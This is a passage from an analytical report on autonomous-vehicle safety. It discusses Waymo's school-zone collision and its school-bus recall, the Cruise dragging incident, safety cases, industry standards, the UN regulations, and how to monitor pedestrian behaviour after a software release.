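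To choose that speed sensibly, the software has to allow for people it cannot detect. If engineers assume there may be a child behind every parked vehicle, the car must crawl along most residential streets, but if they assume there is none, it can drive at the speed limit past a school at drop-off time. The software has to estimate the chance that someone is hidden from context, such as the time of day, a school on the map, a crossing guard or a queue of parents' cars. The car can also gain time by moving further from the parked vehicles. A child running at 3 m/s takes a third of a second to cover each extra metre, and a car at 17 mph travels 2.5 m in that time.

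### The Santa Monica collision

A driverless Waymo hit a child in almost these circumstances, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road between it and a large SUV.

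The car braked and hit her near its right headlight, which suggests she had crossed most of the car's width. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's defence concerns the car's reaction. In a statement that Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes, the company says that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. (The model is presumably NIEON.)

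Waymo's figures are plausible. If the car and the modelled driver both braked at 7 m/s² and reached the girl at the same place, the car would have had to start braking only about 0.3 s sooner to hit her at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer can easily react that much faster than a person. The girl probably benefited greatly, since harm rises steeply with impact speed.

But the comparison puts the modelled driver in the same situation, already travelling at 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast beside a queue of cars outside a school. The effect of a slower approach can be calculated from Waymo's figures, because a car braking at a constant rate loses the same amount of speed squared in every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces speed squared by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than the $15^2 = 225$ needed to stop from 15 mph. With the same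 delay and braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her, wherever she appeared. Driving past a 40 m queue at 10 mph instead of 17 takes less than four seconds longer.

Waymo has a reasonable case on this point too. The car was going 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, but the collision happened only about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the NTSB gives no speed for the car inside the slower zone. A car accelerating gently, at 1 m/s², could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within 7 m.

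Federal investigators are examining how cautiously the car drove as well as how it reacted. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry on 28 January into whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what the company did after the impact. In early September 2026, the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not given a probable cause.

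Tesla, like Waymo, faces questions about how its robotaxis drive in school zones. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition that accuses them of exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos and reported no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate the allegation, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

### School buses and the recall

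The girl in Santa Monica was hard to detect, but a stopped American school bus makes its passengers' presence obvious with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Drivers must stop and wait while children get on and off, because a child may cross in front of or behind the bus.

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then turned left past the stop arm. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, soon reported that Waymos had illegally passed its buses 19 times. The district wrote that one Waymo passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (letter quoted in NPR, *Waymo will recall software after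 its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a new way of predicting other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had caused no trouble. After a release dated 20 August, however, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way.

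The fault illustrates a difficulty with verifying a driving policy piece by piece, because a change to the prediction software made an older, well-intended feature dangerous. Waymo's release process did not catch the problem. The company's engineers identified it in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes on the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

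FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more illegal passes in December and one on 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the passes continued even after Waymo brought two cars to a school district car park in early December and tested them with seven buses for four hours.

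The pass on 12 January had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped correctly on the opposite side of the road and sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The error came from the human check that was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

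On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that the agency will also investigate their causes. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the agency's filing.

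Without the total, it is hard to tell how well the fix worked. The faulty release was widely in use for about two months, and much more time has passed since then. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 12 in the next six, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from five to two. Some later incidents may have had other causes, like the one on 12 January. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period included the summer holiday, and a citation requires somebody to record the pass and report it.

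### After the first impact

A risk formula based on impact speed can also miss harm that comes after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise said in the recall report it filed the following month that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape but disastrous when a person is under the car. The invented harm curve from earlier gives a collision at 3 m/s a harm of 0.02, so a planner that used it would have assigned almost no harm to the manoeuvre. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

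A safe response after an impact therefore depends on whether the car can detect that it may have hit a person and that it can't locate them. In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped almost immediately. A remote worker called 911 and only later directed the car to move to the kerb.

### A lower average without consent

If automated cars injure far fewer people than human drivers, as Waymo's record suggests, one might think that bystanders have no complaint.

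The best argument for accepting a lower average risk without pedestrians' consent is that they never agreed to share the street with drunk or distracted human drivers either. If every pedestrian could veto a new kind of car, none would ever reach the road, and human drivers would go on hitting people who had not consented to that risk. Nobody knows before a crash who the victim will be, so if the new cars reduce the risk to each person, everybody has a reason to accept them, whether or not anyone asks for their consent.

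But the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk falls from ten injuries per million crossings to two for 99 pedestrians in 100, but rises from ten to 50 for the other one, a child who uses a school bus. The average falls by about 75%, even though the child's risk is five times as high as before. The child's parents could fairly object that making other people safer doesn't make up for the added danger to their child.

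It also matters who benefits. Human drivers endanger one another, but most of them also gain from being allowed to drive. A bystander who never uses a robotaxi gains only whatever improvement in safety the cars bring, with no ride and no share of the profit. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them above all else, and passengers are the company's customers. A company can also change the risk from all its cars at once. The software release of August 2025 exposed children in several cities to a new danger within weeks, without their knowledge or their parents'.

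Austin's school district, on behalf of bystanders, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo in an email on 24 November 2025 whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. The district's transport director says that Waymo "disagreed".

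Waymo's good overall record is a strong reason to let it operate in Austin, but a weak reason to refuse the school district's request for a temporary pause at certain hours. The district asked for the pause because of a known fault, and Waymo could have agreed to it while preserving most of the benefit to other pedestrians. Waymo's best reply would be that its passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, and that human drivers also illegally pass school buses. The district has issued more than 7,000 tickets to human drivers for this, compared with 24 to Waymo.

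Those totals don't show who is more dangerous, because there are far more human drivers in the city. An assistant police chief for the district told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who got a ticket did not get a second one. Comparing Waymo's fleet with individual drivers is unfair to Waymo in one respect, since the fleet meets many more buses than any one person does. But a ticket can change how a person drives the next day, while every Waymo keeps making the same mistake until the company corrects the software.

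A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires each group's number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall report includes neither that rate nor Waymo's.

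## Building a safety case for a learned policy among people

Proofs, simulations, safety layers and crash records each support part of the claim that a driving policy is safe. A safety case joins them into one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before cars did. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* lists the usual contents: an explanation of the system, the methods for developing it, the metrics for validating it, and the test results.

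### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The crossing example can illustrate each part of a safety case:

- **Claim:** a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for anyone who steps out when it is at least 22 m away".
- **Evidence:** facts that bear on the claim, such as the results of braking tests on a track.
- **Argument:** the reasoning that connects the two. The braking tests support the claim only if the track was as slippery as the streets where the car will drive.
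- **Assumption:** something the argument relies on but doesn't establish, such as how rarely adults step out when the car is closer than 22 m.
- **Counter-evidence:** facts that weaken the claim. Safety engineers call an observation that would undermine a claim a defeater.

It helps to write the defeaters down before the car goes into service. Otherwise a company can find a separate excuse for each bad result and never revise the claim.

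The word "acceptably" also needs a definition. *Risk Management Core* (2023) concludes from existing safety standards that developers need explicit risk acceptance criteria, which define where unreasonable risk begins. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two common criteria. The first, a positive risk balance, requires the automated car to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. The second, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing systems.

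Both criteria need an estimate of risk. The paper adds it up over all the scenarios the car may meet, which for a finite list gives

$$R = \sum_i e_i\, p_i\, H_i$$

where $e_i$ is how often scenario $i$ occurs, $p_i$ the probability that it ends in a crash, and $H_i$ the harm. For an adult who steps out late, $p_i$ and $H_i$ depend largely on the car, but $e_i$ depends mostly on people. In the two invented towns, it differs by a factor of 100.

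### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including machine learning and the behaviour of pedestrians, but sets no pass mark. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the car is in service.

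ISO 21448 covers danger that arises when nothing has broken. For example, a network that misjudges an adult at the kerb may be working as built, but its abilities are insufficient for the situation. Developers who follow the standard are expected to find the conditions that trigger such failures, consider foreseeable misuse, and reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

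ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the learned components. Under it, a developer sets safety requirements for them, uses data that represent the conditions of use, and argues that the trained component meets its requirements. At the crossing, the developer would have to show that the training and test data contain enough examples of children and wheelchair users. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the complete driving system at Levels 3 and 4. The test scenarios at this stage include other people's foreseeable behaviour.

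None of these documents specifies how often adults must step out before this counts as foreseeable. IEEE 2846, a related standard, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model needs about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but leaves others to set the values.

### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical rules, one for each of two international agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement will let a car made in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the US, China and Canada, added the rules to the 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to put them into its own law. The secretary of the working party that developed the rules expects them to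 enter into force in January 2027.

Both the UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the 1958 agreement, the national vehicle approval authority reviews the case. Under the 1998 agreement, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and test environments that meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

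The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses the draft, quoting its requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and noting the lack of quantitative performance requirements. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises a proposal on how to interpret the comparison with a careful driver. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain their own method, and no method would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with different versions of a careful driver.

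The draft guidance does mention bystanders. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that tests should capture a broad enough range of other road users' real behaviour and characteristics. In another proposal, the research group WMG points out that the operational design domain includes no definition of traffic behaviour. If so, the two invented towns could formally fall within the same domain.

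The European Union already had a rule for fully automated vehicles. According to the European Commission, it requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users. Approval authorities review these documents. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the rule also uses human driving as its baseline, and that it is unclear how a developer should address anything beyond accident statistics.

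In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary decides which vehicles to authorise, and the Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in the UK.

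No US federal rule requires a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, when it suspects a defect. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked the agency to collect mileage data and to record whether remote staff were involved in an incident. NHTSA is instead seeking to renew and streamline its crash-reporting requirements.

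The states fill part of the gap. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and in what conditions driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. Waymo attached the DMV's approval of 21 November 2025 to a letter to the commission about its service. In April 2025, the DMV proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case with their applications. Under a law passed the same year, Texas authorises driverless operators largely on the basis of their own statements.

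### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether new software is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Where a human model matters |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse | How people might misuse the car |
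| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Hardly at all |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its test | Requirements about interaction |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other people start, compared with a reference driver | The other people's movements and the reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers | Simulated crashes and near misses |
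| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | How others react to a stopped car |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in real or simulated service | Simulated traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Results taken from the other criteria |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone | Which behaviour counts as foreseeable |
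| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | What people nearby might be doing |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Expectations that come from simulation |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service | Little, since real people supply the data |

The criteria on collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, vulnerable road users and high severity depend most on a model of human behavior. If simulated adults step into the road too rarely or too slowly, the same error could make the results on all four criteria too favorable, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

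The specialist in charge of each method reports to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout, a cap on mileage or less driving in a city with uncertain weather. Waymo sets targets in advance but doesn't publish them in the paper. No criterion automatically overrides the others, and the company combines them by judgement. This lets experts weigh unusual evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether a strong result on another criterion outweighed a weak one on pedestrians.

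### Two other frameworks

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has also published the structure of its safety case. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays safe when something fails, the company keeps fixing problems, the vehicle copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

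*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through the example of a system that drives in traffic jams, and gives its acceptance criterion as a formula:

$$k_s\,\lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of injuries at severity level $x$, and $k_s$ is presumably a safety factor. If $k_s$ were 2, the system would have to cause less than half as many injuries as human drivers. The condition must hold separately at each severity level, so a system that causes more deaths than human drivers fails even if it causes fewer bruises.

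This is much easier to check than a judgement over twelve criteria. But the framework excludes collisions that result from other people's misconduct and that the system cannot prevent, and whether a collision is preventable depends on when the analysis starts. As in Santa Monica, a car may be unable to avoid a collision by the time somebody appears, but might have avoided it by approaching more slowly.

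### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, has long argued that a self-driving car is not safe enough just because it causes less harm than the average human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the lawyer William Widen, he adds that the car must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. A company whose cars pass stopped school buses would fail this test even with an excellent injury record.

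Waymo responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it uses both standards, overall statistics and good behaviour in each event. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between the two a false one, and their criteria include compliance with traffic rules as well as crash rates. In principle, this meets much of the objection, but it doesn't settle what happens when the standards conflict, as they did when Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours.

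In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman also warns that there may be so many kinds of rare event that fixing each one after it appears makes little difference. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous surprise and each occurs once per billion miles, so that together they occur once per million miles. After 271 million miles, a fleet would have met about 24% of the kinds. Even if engineers had fixed each one perfectly the first time, the fleet would still meet a dangerous surprise every 1.3 million miles.

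Waymo's high-severity criterion partly addresses this, because it includes how quickly engineers are still discovering new dangerous situations. If 50 of the last 1,000 serious conflicts were each the only one of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives about a 5% chance that the next will be of a new kind. Waymo's low injury rate also suggests that its cars handle most surprises without hurting anyone. Neither the discovery rate nor the injury rate shows how the cars would handle a kind of situation that nobody has encountered.

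His third concern is that companies assess themselves. Waymo replies that the people who write its safety case are independent of those who develop and run the methods, and that another internal reviewer checks for bias. These arrangements can catch honest mistakes, but the reviewers Favarò and colleagues describe all work for the company that wants to release the software. They are a poor substitute for an outside assessor with access to the targets and the data.

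### A claim tree for the crossing

A claim tree breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that engineers can test. Here the top claim is that the car does not impose unreasonable risk on people at unsignalled crossings, and it holds only if all five branches hold. "Late" means less than two seconds before the car would arrive at its current speed.

| Branch | Evidence | Assumption about people | Defeater |
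|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects everyone near the kerb | Detection tests sorted by age, height, mobility aid and lighting | The people in the tests resemble those who use these crossings | The car detects small children or wheelchair users much later than other people |
| The car can stop for anyone who doesn't step out late | Braking tests and a proof about the safety layer | People who step out keep moving or stop, and don't turn back into the car's path | Recorded encounters show people turning back where the proof rules it out |
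| The car rarely hits those who do step out late | Simulated conflicts and counts of late step-outs | Simulated people step out as often, and move as fast, as real ones | Counts at real crossings exceed the assumed rate |
| The car doesn't make people less careful | Counts at the same crossings before and after release | Habits settle within the period of the study | Late step-outs are still rising when the study ends |
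| No group bears far more risk than the others | Conflicts and injuries per encounter for each group | The company knows roughly how often each group crosses | One group's rate is several times the average |

The third branch needs a number. Suppose a regulator allows one collision per million encounters (an invented limit). Let $u$ be the probability that somebody steps out late and $h$ the probability that the car then hits them. Ignoring other causes of collisions, the claim requires

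$$u\,h \le 0.000001$$

In the town where one adult in 100,000 steps out late, a car that hits 40% of those who do has four collisions per million encounters and fails. It would pass if a slower approach cut $h$, the share it hits, to 10%. In the town where one in 1,000 steps out late, $h$ would have to be 0.1% or less, so in practice the car would have to give way to nearly everyone at the kerb.

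A careful safety case would therefore include a maximum value of $u$ in the operational design domain, along with the speed limits and weather conditions.

### Testing the assumptions about people

Human-robot interaction research can test most of the assumptions in the table. Researchers can begin by comparing the human model's predictions, stored before the release, with what people do afterwards. For example, they can count how many people stepped out in encounters where the model gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. If the model is right, the count in 100,000 such encounters should be about 100, give or take 10. A count of 150 would show that the model is wrong for the new policy, even if it was right for the old one.

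Groups that are rare in road recordings need separate studies. Researchers can invite wheelchair users, people with poor sight, and children accompanied by their parents to respond in virtual reality to recordings of the car approaching. If one child in 20 would run out, researchers need to test 59 children for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For behaviour that occurs in one child in 1,000, they would need to test almost 3,000. Such studies can therefore find behaviour that is common in these groups, but they are too small to find rare behaviour.

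A company can measure whether people change their habits around a new policy by releasing it to neighbourhoods in random order. Waymo already releases software gradually, but mainly to catch unexpected behaviour by the car. Suppose late step-outs rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per 100,000 encounters where the new policy is running, and from 1.0 to 1.4 where it isn't. Most of the rise then has some other cause, such as better weather. The comparison is less reliable if people often walk between the two areas, and the study must last long enough for habits to form.

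After the release, the company can keep counting late step-outs and set in advance the number at which it will act. Suppose the safety case assumes one per 100,000 encounters, and the company agrees to withdraw the release if it counts 18 or more in a million:

| True rate of late step-outs | Expected count | Chance of reaching 18 |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10 | 1.4% |
| Twice as high | 20 | 70% |
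| Three times as high | 30 | 99% |

If a car meets somebody at an unsignalled crossing every ten miles (also invented), a million encounters take ten million miles. Waymo's Californian fleet drives that far in about four weeks. At Waymo's current rate, that distance would produce only 0.26 pedestrian injury crashes on average. Even if such crashes became three times as common, there would be a 46% chance of seeing none. Counting step-outs can therefore reveal a problem long before the injury statistics do.

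Other indicators could include how often people turn back halfway across, how often the car brakes hard near a crossing, and how long people wait at the kerb. A lower threshold could trigger a milder response, such as making the car approach crossings more slowly. A regulator should hold a copy of the thresholds, because a company whose service is growing will be tempted to raise them.

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service. The working group has left some of these questions for later, and its list of future topics includes remote assistance and displays that signal to people outside the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the group's December 2026 meeting includes safety-case provisions and interactions with other road users.

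### Which evidence survives retraining

A company writes its safety case for one version of the software and then retrains the policy. Some of the evidence still applies:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Braking tests | Still valid if the vehicle hasn't changed |
| Proof about a fixed safety layer | Still valid if it holds for any policy and the layer hasn't changed |
| Proof about the policy network | Lost, because the weights have changed |
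| Simulated tests | Engineers can reuse the scenarios but must run them again |
| Studies of how people respond | Valid as far as the new policy moves like the old one |
| Crash record | Counts in part |

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running candidate software through a set of scenarios, some carried over from earlier releases. If engineers trained the new policy on cases that the old one failed, passing those cases is only weak evidence that it will handle similar ones it wasn't trained on, so they should keep some scenarios out of training.

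Engineers also can't assume an unchanged part is still safe, as the school-bus recall showed. The UN working group still lists software updates and the thresholds for dealing with them as topics to address.

The crash record is the hardest evidence to carry over to a new release. Favarò and colleagues use data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant and in scope". One way to apply this is to give the old miles less weight. At a tenth of the weight, Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles become 0.7 crashes in 27 million miles, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.16 per million miles. This is less than half the human benchmark of 0.34, so the new release would pass without driving any miles of its own. If the old miles get no weight, the new release needs 8.7 million miles without such a crash to pass.

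The weight given to the old policy's record largely decides the result, so engineers have to justify it. They can run both policies through the same approaches to occupied crossings and compare when each one brakes. If the braking times are nearly identical, people have little reason to respond differently, and a high weight is reasonable. If the new policy starts braking a second later, the earlier counts of when people step out may no longer apply, even if the old policy injured few people.
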